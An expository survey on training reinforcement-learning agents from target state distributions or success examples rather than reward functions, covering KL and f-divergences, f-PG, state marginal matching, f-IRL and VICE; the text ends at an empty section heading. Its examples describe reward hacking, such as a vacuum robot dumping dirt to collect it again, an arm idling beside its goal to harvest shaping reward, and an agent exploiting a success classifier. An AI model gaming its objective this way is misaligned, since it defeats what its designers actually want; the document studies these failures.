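# Specifying an agent's goal by a target distribution or by examples instead of a reward function

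## Rewards, state distributions and how distributions are compared

Reinforcement learning trains an artificial agent by trial and error. The designer normally states the agent's goal as a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each situation the agent may reach, and training adjusts the agent's behaviour to make the total of those numbers as large as possible. The designer can instead specify how often each situation should occur, or collect recordings of situations in which the task is finished, and train the agent until the situations it brings about resemble those specified or recorded. Researchers have tried this on simulated and real robots and, more recently, on language models.

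### States, actions and rewards

A state is a description of the agent's situation at one moment. For a robot vacuum cleaner, it might include the robot's position, its battery charge and where the dirt is. An action is something the agent can do in a state, such as turning left or switching on the suction. The state and action together determine the probability of each possible next state. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, usually a neural network that gives each available action a probability. The reward function R assigns a number to each state, or to each pair of state and action.

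An agent receives rewards over many steps, and researchers usually give later ones less weight. They multiply the reward at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one.

Training pushes total reward up whether or not the reward function captures what the designer wants. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Artificial Intelligence*, warned that "you often get what you ask for": an agent scored on the amount of dirt it cleans up could bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it up. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) gives a version in which a vacuum cleaner repeatedly dumps dirt on the ground to collect it again. The designer wants a clean floor, but the reward counts dirt collected. These aims agree as long as the robot only picks up dirt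 that was already there, and conflict once it discovers dumping. Reward misspecification is the difference between what the reward function scores and what the designer wants. The dumping is an example of reward hacking, because it scores well on the given reward but badly by the designer's real aim.

Russell and Norvig added that one really wants to measure how clean the floor is, but that weighing the dirt is easier. This problem is worse in larger tasks. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) give the example of a self-driving car, whose reward would have to weigh arrival time against passenger comfort and traffic law, though several of these are hard to measure. They consider reward functions for complex tasks to be nearly always misspecified in practice.

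### The state distribution

A policy at work in its environment produces a stream of states, and the state distribution is the share of its time that the agent spends in each one. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, explain it as a frequency count: run the policy for infinitely many episodes and count how often each state turns up. With discounting, the share of state s is

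d(s) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s)

where P(sₜ = s) is the probability that the agent is in state s at step t, and t runs over 0, 1, 2 and so on. The factor (1 − γ) makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose that γ = 0.9 and that a robot starts in the hall, moves to the kitchen at its first step and stays there. The hall gets a share of 0.1 and the kitchen gets 0.9. For episodes of a fixed length, Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching*, use a plain average over the steps instead. Other names for the state distribution are occupancy measure, state visitation distribution and state marginal.

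Expected reward has a simple form in these terms. Take the discounted total, scale it by the same factor (1 − γ), and change the order of the two sums:

J = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Σₛ P(sₜ = s) R(s) = Σₛ d(s) R(s)

So the expected reward is the sum, over all states, of the share of time spent in each state multiplied by that state's reward. If the kitchen is worth 1 and the hall 0, the robot above earns 0.9. Laidlaw and colleagues write the same equation for pairs of state and action. Two policies with the same state distribution therefore earn the same expected reward under every reward function on states, even if they visit the states in a different order. Neither a state distribution nor a reward function on states can express "kitchen before hall" unless the state itself includes a record of where the robot has been.

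### Target distributions

A target distribution p(s) is the state distribution that the designer wants the agent to produce. Lee and colleagues imagine a roboticist who assigns low probability to dangerous states, whatever the task. In *f-IRL*, Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) list other targets: a uniform distribution over all states if the agent should explore, a bell curve centred on the goal if it should go somewhere, or a distribution in which it never visits certain unsafe states. This last target may be easier to specify than a penalty of the right size. A designer who cannot write a formula for p can supply recorded states as samples from it. For a language model, the counterpart of the state distribution is the probability that the model gives to each possible text.

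The simplest target distribution puts all probability on one goal state. *f-Policy Gradients* (Agarwal, Stone and colleagues, 2023) trains agents directly against such targets. *Adversarial Intrinsic Motivation for Reinforcement Learning* (Durugkar, Niekum and colleagues, 2021) points out that an agent cannot match such a target exactly unless it starts at the goal, because reaching the goal takes time. Under the discounted formula, the starting state alone has probability at least 1 − γ. Training can then only bring the agent's distribution close to the target, and what counts as close depends on the measure used to compare the two.

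### Measures of difference

A divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero when they are equal. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, is the one that researchers use most in this field. It has two directions. With d for the agent's distribution and p for the target,

KL(agent‖target) = Σₛ d(s) ln [d(s) / p(s)]

KL(target‖agent) = Σₛ p(s) ln [p(s) / d(s)]

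The KL divergence D(p‖q) is a sum over states, weighted by their probabilities under p. A state with zero probability under p adds nothing to the sum, and a state with positive probability under p but zero probability under q makes the sum infinite. D(p‖q) and D(q‖p) are both zero when the distributions are equal, but Amos (2026), in *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions*, notes that they can favour different solutions when the model is not flexible enough to reproduce the target.

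The terms "forward" and "reverse" KL are used inconsistently. Ni and colleagues call KL(agent‖target) reverse, while Agarwal and colleagues call it forward, so naming the arguments is clearer.

Both directions of the KL divergence belong to a larger family, the f-divergences. Each f-divergence has the form Σₛ p(s) f(d(s)/p(s)), where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Setting f(u) = u ln u gives KL(agent‖target), and f(u) = −ln u gives KL(target‖agent). Setting f(u) = ½(u − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence, which grows faster than KL(agent‖target) where the agent visits a state far more often than the target does. The Jensen–Shannon divergence averages the KL divergences of the two distributions from their equal mixture, so it is always finite.

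An f-divergence depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities in each state, not on which states are near each other. If the agent never visits the states where the target distribution has positive probability, the f-divergence is the same however far the agent is from them.

The Wasserstein distance takes into account how far apart states are. If the agent's distribution is heaps of earth, one on each state, and the target is another arrangement of the same earth, the Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one arrangement into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved multiplied by the distance it travels. Durugkar and colleagues chose it for single-goal targets because it stays informative when the two distributions do not overlap. An agent stuck three steps from the goal is closer to the target than one stuck thirty steps away, although the KL divergence is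 infinite in both directions for both agents. The drawback is that somebody has to choose the distance between states. Durugkar and colleagues count the steps the agent needs, because distance on a map would treat two squares on opposite sides of a wall as neighbours.

### An example with three rooms

A cleaning robot works in a kitchen, a hall and a study, which lie in a row. Its designer wants it to spend 80 per cent of its time in the kitchen, 20 per cent in the hall and none in the study, so the target distribution is (0.8, 0.2, 0). One agent never leaves the kitchen, so its state distribution is (1, 0, 0). Another wanders through all three rooms, and its state distribution is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2).

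For the agent that stays in the kitchen, KL(agent‖target) is 1 × ln(1/0.8) = 0.22, while KL(target‖agent) is infinite because it contains the term 0.2 × ln(0.2/0) for the hall. For the wandering agent, KL(agent‖target) is infinite because the agent spends time in the study, which has zero probability under the target. Its KL(target‖agent) is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.2) = 0.23.

| Agent | KL(agent‖target) | KL(target‖agent) | Jensen–Shannon | Wasserstein (neighbouring rooms one step apart) |
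|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in the kitchen (1, 0, 0) | 0.22 | infinite | 0.075 | 0.2 |
| Wanders (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | infinite | 0.23 | 0.076 | 0.4 |

KL(agent‖target) penalizes the agent for going where the target has little or no probability, and KL(target‖agent) penalizes it for neglecting places where the target has some. If the study has an open stairwell, the designer should care about KL(agent‖target). If the hall must be cleaned, the designer should care about KL(target‖agent), which is large when the agent neglects the hall. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is nearly the same for the two agents. The Wasserstein distance is larger for the wandering agent, because matching the target requires moving a fifth of its probability two rooms, from the study to the kitchen.

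Researchers call KL(agent‖target) mode-seeking and KL(target‖agent) mode-covering, where a mode is a peak of the target. *TMPO* (2026), which presents a method for training diffusion models (the networks behind many image generators), explains the contrast by the same zero and infinite terms. Collapsing onto a single mode does carry a penalty under KL(agent‖target), although *TMPO* states that a policy can do so "without penalty". The robot that stays in the kitchen incurs a penalty of 0.22, and in general an agent that visits only states holding a share m of the target incurs at least ln(1/m), which is 0.69 for one of two equal peaks. Because the penalty is finite, an agent may accept it if the other peak is hard to reach. The choice of direction matters less close to the target. By Pinsker's inequality, if the KL in either direction is δ, no state's share differs from its target share by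 more than √(δ/2).

The choice also determines which samples are needed. KL(agent‖target) is an average over states the agent visits, which training produces anyway, whereas KL(target‖agent) is an average over the target, which may be hard to sample from. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026), on training language models to reason, treats KL(target‖agent) as the ideal because it preserves several kinds of solution, but uses an approximation because the exact version is intractable.

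### KL(agent‖target) as a reward plus an entropy

Splitting the logarithm in the definition of KL(agent‖target) gives

KL(agent‖target) = Σₛ d(s) ln d(s) − Σₛ d(s) ln p(s) = −H(d) − E[ln p(s)]

Minimising KL(agent‖target) is the same as maximising E[ln p(s)] + H(d), where p(s) is the target probability of state s, E is the average over the states the agent visits, and H(d) = −Σₛ d(s) ln d(s) is the entropy of the agent's state distribution d. Lee and colleagues build their training method on this identity. The entropy is zero when the agent is always in the same state and largest when it divides its time equally among all states.

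The term E[ln p(s)] has the form of an expected reward, with ln p(s) as the reward for state s. An agent that maximized only this term would go to the most likely state under the target and stay there. In the three rooms, the reward is ln 0.8 = −0.22 in the kitchen and ln 0.2 = −1.61 in the hall, so an agent that stays in the kitchen gets −0.22, while an agent that matches the target gets −0.50 on average. Adding the entropy gives the matching agent the higher total. Its entropy is 0.50, which brings its total to 0, while the agent in the kitchen has zero entropy, so its total is still −0.22.

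The entropy here is that of the states, whereas many reinforcement learning methods reward entropy in the choice of actions. The two differ because a robot can act quite randomly and still stay in one corner. Lee and colleagues also observe that the entropy term depends on the agent's own policy, so the sum is not an ordinary reward function. Researchers disagree about how much this matters.

For KL(target‖agent) the same step gives −Σₛ p(s) ln d(s) − H(p). The target is fixed, so H(p) is constant, and training can lower the divergence only by raising the average log-probability that the agent's distribution gives to states drawn from the target.

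### The main views

Advocates of describing the desired states, including Agarwal and colleagues, hold that a designer who writes down a distribution can do without reward numbers and avoid the mistakes that come with them. Fu and colleagues prefer examples of success, because a person can show what a finished task looks like without knowing how to do it. The blog post *Don't argmax distribution match* (2022) proposes keeping the reward function but converting it into a target distribution for the agent to match, arguing that the exact maximum of an imperfect reward is likely to be a bad outcome. Some hold that a target is a reward in another form. Fu and colleagues also remark that any reward can serve as a log-probability, and johnswentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021) argues that maximising expected utility is equivalent to making the world easy to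 describe under a fixed probabilistic model.

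## The case for describing the wanted states as a distribution

The most direct reward for an agent that must reach a goal is 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. This reward represents the task correctly but is hard to learn from, because an agent that has never reached the goal gets 0 whatever it does. Designers therefore often add a shaping reward, a smaller reward for signs of progress such as moving closer to the goal. Agarwal and colleagues object that the policy that maximizes the combined reward may no longer be the best policy for the task. They omit the shaping reward and train the agent to reduce the divergence between its own state distribution and a target distribution placed at the goal.

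### How a shaping reward can change the best behaviour

Durugkar and colleagues appear to have found such a failure. They trained simulated robot arms with FAIRL, an imitation method from Ghasemipour and colleagues, on tasks in which the episode ended as soon as the arm reached its goal. FAIRL's reward is positive near the target, and the arms did not learn the tasks at all. After the researchers rescaled the reward to be always negative, FAIRL did about as well as their own method. They hypothesize that the arms had stopped just short of the goal to keep collecting reward.

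Rewarding an agent for being near the goal can teach it to wait there instead of finishing. Suppose that reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while every step spent next to the goal earns 0.2. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, an agent that waits beside the goal forever collects a discounted return of 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2, twice what it gets for finishing.

The objection about changed behaviour does not apply to one kind of shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that a designer can give each state s a number Φ(s), called a potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′, without changing which policy is best. The additions cancel along any route except at its two ends, so an agent gains nothing by waiting beside the goal. Agarwal and colleagues have two further objections that apply to every form of shaping. A shaping reward requires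 knowledge of the environment, either from a person or from data, so they expect it to transfer badly to an unknown one. They also cite a finding by Booth and colleagues (2023) that shaping which helps one learning algorithm may not be best for another.

### State marginal matching

The idea of training on the state distribution came partly from work on exploration. Lee and colleagues wanted a single policy that visits states in chosen proportions before anyone has set a task, so that the agent can later find new goals quickly. Their method, state marginal matching, minimises KL(agent‖target). It gives each state s the score ln p(s) − ln d(s), where p is the target distribution and d is the agent's state distribution. The score is positive for states the agent visits less often than the target specifies and negative for states it visits more often.

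Because the score changes whenever the agent does, Lee and colleagues train two models in turn. A density model estimates how often the agent visits each state, and the policy then trains on the score computed from that estimate. Simple alternation can make the policy oscillate. In a small gridworld, the policy moved to the left half, the right half scored higher once the density model was updated, and the policy moved there instead. Lee and colleagues stop the oscillation with fictitious play, a procedure from game theory in which each side responds to the average of the other's past versions. At the start of each episode, the agent draws a policy at random from a collection gathered throughout training, and only the collection as a whole matches the target.

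One test of the method used a three-fingered robot hand that turns a valve, with a target distribution that made all valve angles equally likely. After training in simulation, the real hand turned the valve further in both directions than one trained with soft actor-critic, a standard method that encourages varied actions. On a simulated arm with a block, the trained policy found new goals with a success rate 20 per cent higher than that of the next best exploration method.

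A uniform target mostly tests exploration. In an experiment more relevant to a designer who wants particular states, Lee and colleagues gave higher probability to states with the block on the left half of the table. State marginal matching ended up half as far from this target as soft actor-critic, but a simple bonus for rarely visited states did equally well, and no method matched the target exactly.

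Lee and colleagues also show that the right target distribution can differ from the probabilities of where the goal lies. Suppose that a goal lies in one place with probability 0.8 and in another with probability 0.2, and that the agent should find it in as few episodes as possible. Lee and colleagues derive an upper bound on the expected number of episodes, and the target that minimises this bound is proportional to the square root of the goal probabilities. In this example, the agent visits the places two-thirds and one-third of the time, and the bound is 0.8/(2/3) + 0.2/(1/3) = 1.8 episodes. The bound is 2 episodes for the more natural choice of visiting the places in proportion to the goal probabilities.

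### Turning a target into a reward

The score in state marginal matching is useful only during one stage of training. Ni and colleagues' method, f-IRL, instead searches for a fixed reward function that will lead an agent trained on it from scratch to match the target distribution. The method repeatedly trains an agent on the current reward, estimates the agent's state distribution, and raises the reward along trajectories rich in states that the agent visits less often than the target requires.

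Ni and colleagues tested f-IRL on the fingertip of a two-jointed simulated arm. One target was a bell curve around a single goal, and the other was a mixture of two bell curves around two goals. f-IRL matched both more closely than the imitation methods they compared it with, whose training was unstable. They also learned a reward from recordings of a four-legged simulated "ant" running forward, and used it to train an ant with two of its legs shrunken and disabled. This ant scored 141, whereas a policy copied from the healthy ant scored −30. An older method of learning rewards scored 146, and training on the true reward gave 316. Ni and colleagues see writing a reward by hand as the problem, and they accept one that a program derives from the target.

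Durugkar and colleagues also derive a reward from the target, in a method called adversarial intrinsic motivation. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which for a single goal is the average number of steps still needed to reach the goal from the states the agent visits. Measuring these step counts directly is as hard as evaluating the policy, so they instead train a network to give each state a score. They train it to maximize the gap between the goal's score and the average score of the visited states, while limiting the change in score to at most 1 per step on average. This gap estimates the Wasserstein distance. The agent receives the score as its reward, which leads it toward higher-scoring states.

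They prove that, if actions have deterministic outcomes, the policy that minimises this distance is also the best policy under the reward of 1 at the goal. When outcomes are uncertain, the two policies can differ. Suppose one route always takes 10 steps, while another takes 1 or 21 steps with equal chance. With γ = 0.9, the expected discounted reward is 0.35 for the sure route and 0.50 for the gamble, so an agent that maximises reward takes the gamble. The Wasserstein distance is 4.1 for the sure route and 6.5 for the gamble, so an agent that minimises it takes the sure route. A designer who wants punctual deliveries might prefer the Wasserstein distance.

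Their first test was in a gridworld that later work reused. Durugkar's *Estimation and Control of Visitation Distributions for Reinforcement Learning* describes it as a ten-by-ten grid with four possible moves and no randomness. The goal lies inside a room, and the agent has to walk around the walls to find the doorway. With the learned reward, the agent reached the goal after 100 updates. With the other exploration and shaping methods, it never did, even with five times as much experience. The learned reward also sped up training on three of four simulated robot-arm tasks, by nearly as much as a reward based on the true distance. On the fourth, in which the arm strikes an object that must slide to the goal, neither reward helped much.

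In *DisCo RL*, Nasiriany, Pong and colleagues (2021) use a distribution to describe tasks that have more than one acceptable outcome. When a robot packs items into a box, the items' positions relative to the box matter. A single state can't express this, but a Gaussian distribution in which the positions of the items and the box are correlated can. The policy takes the distribution's parameters as input, so one trained policy can perform many tasks. Training maximises the average log-probability of the agent's states under the distribution rather than matching the distribution, so the agent can settle on the most likely outcome and ignore the others.

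### f-Policy Gradients

Agarwal and colleagues, who include Durugkar, go further and do without a learned reward as well. Their method is called f-Policy Gradients, or f-PG. The quantity to be minimised is an f-divergence between the agent's state distribution d and the target p:

J = Σₛ p(s) f(d(s)/p(s))

The policy π has adjustable parameters θ, and the gradient of J with respect to θ is

∇J = Σₛ f′(d(s)/p(s)) ∇d(s)

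where f′ is the derivative of f. The weight f′(d(s)/p(s)) is the rate at which the divergence grows as the agent spends more time in state s. An agent cannot set d(s) directly, because it controls only its actions. Agarwal and colleagues therefore rewrite the gradient as an average over trajectories, up to a constant factor:

∇J ∝ E[ (Σₜ ∇ ln π(aₜ|sₜ)) × (Σₜ f′(d(sₜ)/p(sₜ))) ]

The left-hand sum is the change in θ that would make the actions on this trajectory more probable. The right-hand sum is the total weight of the states on it. Training moves θ against the gradient, which makes actions less probable on trajectories with a high total weight and more probable on those with a low total weight.

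The term −f′ takes the place of the reward in ordinary policy-gradient methods. Agarwal and colleagues argue that it is not a reward, because it depends on the policy and training does not maximise its average. How much this matters depends on the divergence. For KL(target‖agent), f′ is −p(s)/d(s), which averages −1 over the agent's states for every policy that visits all the target states. Maximising the average of −f′ would therefore teach the agent nothing, although the gradient above still points towards the target. For KL(agent‖target), the average of f′ is the divergence plus 1, so maximising the average of −f′ is the same as minimising the divergence.

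Each round of training begins with a choice of goal. The agent runs its current policy to collect new trajectories. A kernel density estimator then estimates d by placing a small bump on every visited state and adding the bumps up. Finally, the program computes the weights and updates the policy several times, limiting how far the updates can move it.

When the goal is a single state, the target probability p(s) is zero everywhere else, so the ratio d(s)/p(s) is undefined there. Agarwal and colleagues replace the zeros with a small number ε.

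### What happens before the agent has found the goal

The robot moves between a kitchen, a hall and a study in a row, and its goal is the study. With ε = 0.01, the target is 0.01 each for the kitchen and the hall and 0.98 for the study. So far the robot has spent 90 per cent of its time in the kitchen, 10 per cent in the hall and none in the study. The ratio u = d(s)/p(s) is therefore 90 in the kitchen and 10 in the hall. The table gives the resulting weights, and the weight of the study once the robot spends 1 per cent of its time there.

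| Divergence | Weight f′(u) | Kitchen | Hall | Study, at a 1 per cent share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(agent‖target) | 1 + ln u | 5.5 | 3.3 | −3.6 |
| Chi-squared | u − 1 | 89 | 9 | −0.99 |
| Jensen–Shannon | ½ ln(2u/(1 + u)) | 0.34 | 0.30 | −2.0 |
| KL(target‖agent) | −1/u | −0.01 | −0.10 | −98 |

The kitchen and the hall are equally improbable under the target, but the hall has the lower weight in every row because the robot has been there less. Training therefore makes the robot spend less time in the kitchen and more in the hall, from which it will eventually step into the study. Agarwal and colleagues summarise this on a poster, where they write that the weight is low at the goal and in rarely visited states, though a passage in the paper describes the opposite. A reward of 1 in the study would give the robot no signal at this stage.

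The strength of this push towards unexplored regions depends heavily on the divergence. For KL(agent‖target), the gap between kitchen and hall is 2.2, which is comparable to the pull of the study once the robot has found it. For KL(target‖agent), the gap is only 0.09, against a pull of about 98. Agarwal and colleagues found the same pattern when they plotted the weights for a simulated two-jointed arm, where the push was clearest for KL(agent‖target) and the chi-squared divergence.

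### When matching the target gives the best goal-reaching policy

For a target with all its probability on one goal state g, and without the smoothing by ε, any f-divergence reduces to

D = f(d(g)) + f′(∞)(1 − d(g))

where f′(∞) is the limit of f′(u) as u grows. For KL(target‖agent), f(u) is −ln u and f′(∞) is 0, which leaves

KL(target‖agent) = −ln d(g)

The divergence, KL(target‖agent), is minus the logarithm of d(g), the share of time the agent spends at the goal. It falls as that share rises, from 0.69 when the agent spends half its time there to 0.11 when it spends nine-tenths. With a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, the expected reward is d(g), so the policy that minimises the divergence also maximises this reward.

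Agarwal and colleagues prove the same for every f-divergence with a finite f′(∞). The derivative of D with respect to d(g) is f′(d(g)) − f′(∞), which is never positive because f is convex and so f′ never decreases. The theorem covers KL(target‖agent), the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the total variation distance, which for a single goal is 1 − d(g).

It does not cover KL(agent‖target) or the chi-squared divergence, for which f′(∞) is infinite. KL(agent‖target), which the paper labels "FKL", also favours a high entropy of the agent's states, so the trained agent gives up some time at the goal in order to spread out. With the smoothed target, the quantity it minimises is approximately

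(1 − d(g)) ln(1/ε) − H(d)

So ε sets the weight of time at the goal relative to variety. The penalty per unit of time away from the goal is 4.6 when ε = 0.01 and 13.8 when ε is one in a million.

The guarantee and the exploration come from different versions of the method. Agarwal and colleagues show that, with an exact single-state target, the gradient is proportional to the gradient of the expected number of visits to the goal. If no trajectory has reached the goal, the estimate of that gradient is zero, and the agent is no better off than with the reward of 1 and 0. The gradient pushes the agent from the kitchen to the hall only because ε is greater than zero. They write that smoothing preserves the optimal policy, but their proof is for the unsmoothed target. With smoothing, the result holds only approximately, and the approximation improves as ε gets smaller.

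### Experiments

Agarwal and colleagues first tested f-PG in Durugkar's walled gridworld. After 500 updates, f-PG had found the way around the wall with both directions of the KL divergence. Adversarial intrinsic motivation also found it, but GAIL, an imitation method, did not. GAIL trains a discriminator network to tell the agent's states from goal states, and rewards the agent for states the discriminator classifies as goal states. As the theory predicts, the f-PG agent trained on KL(target‖agent) took the best route to the goal, while the one trained on KL(agent‖target) spread its time widely over the grid.

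Three larger tests used the Point Maze environments, in which the agent pushes a ball through a two-dimensional maze, with a new starting point and goal in each episode. Agarwal and colleagues trained f-PG on KL(agent‖target). They compared it with proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning method, which they trained on the plain reward of 1 and 0, either alone or with one of several learned shaping rewards. They averaged success over 100 episodes and three training runs, and reported it as curves without exact numbers. In the smallest maze, most methods did about equally well. In the medium and large mazes, f-PG did best, and several of the shaping rewards did worse than the plain reward alone.

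That last result is the paper's main evidence against shaping, though it supports a narrower claim than the paper's opening one. Agarwal and colleagues say they added the shaping rewards using the method of Ng, Harada and Russell, which leaves the best policy unchanged. If so, the shaping rewards cannot have failed by making the wrong behaviour optimal. They more likely disrupted learning, because the networks that supplied them were changing during training. When Agarwal and colleagues used the weight from their own method as a shaping reward, it also did poorly.

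Agarwal and colleagues also compared the methods in mazes with the start and goal far apart, and on FetchReach, in which a simulated arm moves its gripper to a point. f-PG had higher success rates than GAIL and adversarial intrinsic motivation, and its results varied much less between runs. They attribute this to the discriminators, which can perfectly separate the agent's states from the goal when the two do not overlap, and then give little indication of which way to go.

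They also compared divergences in the three original mazes. KL(agent‖target) did best and chi-squared second best, although the optimality theorem covers neither. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this result to the need to explore large mazes, which fits the weights in the table above. The experiments show that f-PG can find distant goals without a shaping reward, but they used three runs per method and tasks described by a few coordinates. They did not test f-PG on camera images or other high-dimensional states, where kernel density estimates become unreliable.

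### Limits and later work

Agarwal and colleagues name two limits of f-PG. It is on-policy, meaning it learns only from trajectories produced by the current policy or a very recent one, so it needs a lot of fresh experience. They also did not test targets with several peaks. Ni and colleagues tried a target with two peaks in 2020, but on an arm that could easily reach both.

*Dense and Diverse Goal Coverage in Multi Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses tasks in which the agent should find many goal states and visit them nearly equally often. Unlike in state marginal matching, the designer does not need to know the distribution of goals beforehand, but the agent still receives a reward that marks the goals.

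*Learning To Sample From Diffusion Models Via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the direct approach to diffusion models, which produce a sample by removing noise step by step. Like f-PG, the method minimises an f-divergence between state distributions without learning a reward. It matches the data at the intermediate noise levels as well as at the end. The paper rightly criticises f-PG for having noisy gradients on long trajectories, which arise because the gradient multiplies one sum over the whole trajectory by another. The paper attributes the noise to f-PG matching only final states, which is not quite right, since f-PG adds up weights over every state of a trajectory.

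The time shares used so far are averages, and an agent can have the right average while its behaviour drifts or swings between extremes. *Dissimilarity-Based Markov Decision Processes for Stabilizing State Distributions* (2026) addresses the distribution at each moment. Its policy takes the current distribution as an input and learns to move it to the target and hold it there. The paper gives conditions under which the best policy makes the target stable, and tests the approach by regulating the spread of a simulated running robot's speeds. To train the policy, it converts the target into rewards and uses standard reinforcement learning algorithms.

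Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure*, also want to avoid rewards but do not use a divergence. Their agent learns from every trajectory in two ways. It imitates the trajectory as a correct way to reach the place where it ended, and it learns how poor the same actions were for reaching the original goal. To judge how near it came to that goal, the agent uses a network that learns from how close together states occur in the agent's own experience.

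### Whether avoiding rewards avoids misspecification

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, by circumventing rewards, f-PG "can avoid issues that arise with reward misspecification", but they don't test this experimentally. In all their comparisons the task reward was correct, and they measured how well each method learned to earn it. The claim therefore rests on argument. The three advantages to consider are the absence of shaping terms, the use of low target probabilities to keep the agent away from danger, and the ability to describe several acceptable outcomes.

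A designer who names a goal state and a small ε does not have to write a formula for progress, so cannot get one wrong. But the optimality theorem shows that the same behaviour is optimal for a single-goal target and for a reward of 1 at the goal. If the designer has chosen the wrong goal, both are equally wrong. A vacuum cleaner whose target is "dust container full" can still reach it by dumping dirt and collecting it again. Either a target of "floor clean" or a reward for a clean floor would prevent this.

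The choice of target distribution can also reintroduce reward shaping. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a bell curve centred on the goal makes ln p(s) equal, up to constants, to minus the squared distance from the goal, which is one of the most common shaping rewards. In a maze, this distance is misleading wherever a wall separates the agent from the goal. The entropy term helps the agent get past the wall, but the designer has still chosen a measure of progress. Zhang and colleagues make the broader point that giving an agent goals does not by itself remove the problem of specifying rewards, because training often still needs a reward or distance function to judge progress. They note that for a robot that senses its surroundings by laser, the geometric distance between two readings is a poor measure of how far apart the places are.

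Low target probabilities discourage dangerous states only under some divergences. If the target gives a stairwell a probability of one in a million and the robot spends 1 per cent of its time there, the stairwell adds 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.000001) = 0.09 to KL(agent‖target). Lowering the target probability to one in a trillion raises the amount only to 0.23. The designer therefore need not get the figure exactly right, which supports Ni and colleagues' view that naming unsafe states is easier than tuning penalties. But because the penalty grows so slowly, a low probability does not rule the stairwell out, and the robot may still enter it if doing so lets it match the target better elsewhere. Setting the probability to zero makes the divergence infinite for every policy that enters the stairwell, however rarely.

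A single-goal target gives no such protection under the divergences that the optimality theorem covers. The divergence depends only on the time spent at the goal, so a minute in the stairwell counts the same as a minute in the hall. The robot will take a dangerous shortcut if doing so gets it to the goal sooner on average. The guarantee of optimal goal-reaching and the safety constraint therefore come from different choices of target and divergence.

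A target distribution can also require the hand-chosen weights that a designer hopes to avoid. Lee and colleagues wanted a robot arm to keep a block on the table, stay close to it and make small movements. They wrote each wish as a reward term, multiplied the terms by 20, 1 and 0.1, and took the exponential of the sum as the target distribution. Any error in those weights would have carried over into the target. The uniform distribution over valve angles didn't require them to weight the angles, but they still added terms to discourage fast joint movements and unusual finger positions.

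A distribution is most clearly useful when several outcomes are acceptable. It can spread probability over all the places where a box might stand, or require two outcomes in fixed proportions. Nasiriany and colleagues showed in robot tasks that an agent can use such a description, though their agent did not have to produce the whole range of outcomes. Ni and colleagues came closest to directly testing whether an agent can match a distribution, using an arm with two goals. The state in that test was the position of a fingertip, which a person can describe with a bell curve, but nobody can write down the probability of every camera image of a correctly packed box. For more complex distributions, Nasiriany and colleagues use a neural network that compresses each state into a short code, and define the distribution over these codes. They warn that setting the distribution's parameters by hand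 may be practically impossible, so they fit them to examples of success.

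## The case for showing examples of success

In some methods, the designer provides only success examples, which are recorded states (often images) of the finished task. The agent trains until it can bring about similar states.

Fu and colleagues contrast success examples with demonstrations, which require an expert who can carry out the task from start to finish. Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021) add in *Replacing Rewards with Examples* that a person can produce the examples using something the robot lacks, such as a second arm, or find them on the internet. To teach a robot to open a door, the person only needs observations of open doors.

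The case is strongest for robots that see through a camera, because a reward formula then needs a way to find the objects in the image. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) lists equipment that earlier projects installed just to compute a reward: thermal cameras to track liquids, motion capture to track objects, and accelerometers to tell whether a door was open. Each new task needs new equipment, and the robot cannot learn in a place that lacks it.

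### A success classifier as the reward

The simplest way to use examples is to train a success classifier, a network that estimates the probability that a state is a success. The designer collects examples of success and some of failure, trains the classifier to tell them apart, and trains the agent using the logarithm of the estimated probability as its reward. Singh and colleagues note that this logarithm often rises smoothly as the agent approaches the goal, so it can guide an agent that has not yet succeeded.

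The weakness is that the classifier learns only what it needs to separate the two sets. Suppose a robot has to push a mug onto a coaster, and the failures come from random arm movements that rarely touch the mug. The classifier can separate the sets perfectly by checking whether the mug has left its starting place, but it will then also give a high score to a mug on the floor. Because the agent is trained to seek high-scoring states, it is likely to find this one. According to Singh and colleagues, a fixed set of failures prevents such exploitation only if it covers the whole state space.

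### VICE

Fu and colleagues' method, variational inverse control with events (VICE), keeps training the classifier while the agent learns. It treats success as an event that happens in each state with some probability, and repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its states and actions.
2. Train the classifier to tell the success examples from these records.
3. Update the policy to make the event more probable according to the classifier.

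If the policy learns to leave a mug on the floor because the classifier scores that state highly, the next batch of failures will contain many mugs on the floor, and their score will drop. The policy then has to find other high-scoring states. If the classifier keeps lowering the scores of false successes, only states that resemble the examples will still score highly.

One complication is that the agent's records include its real successes, and the classifier has to treat these as failures too. VICE deals with this by giving the classifier a fixed form,

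D(s, a) = p(s, a) / [p(s, a) + π(a|s)]

where p is a learned model of the success examples and π(a|s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s. As the agent improves, D falls towards ½ in the successful states, because the agent's behaviour there becomes hard to tell from the examples, but p does not have to fall. The agent's reward is

ln D − ln(1 − D) = ln p(s, a) − ln π(a|s)

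The second term rewards variety in the agent's actions. Fu and colleagues show that training on this reward minimises KL(agent‖target), where the target is the learned p. So VICE is a form of distribution matching in which the designer supplies the target only as samples.

### When and how often the event should happen

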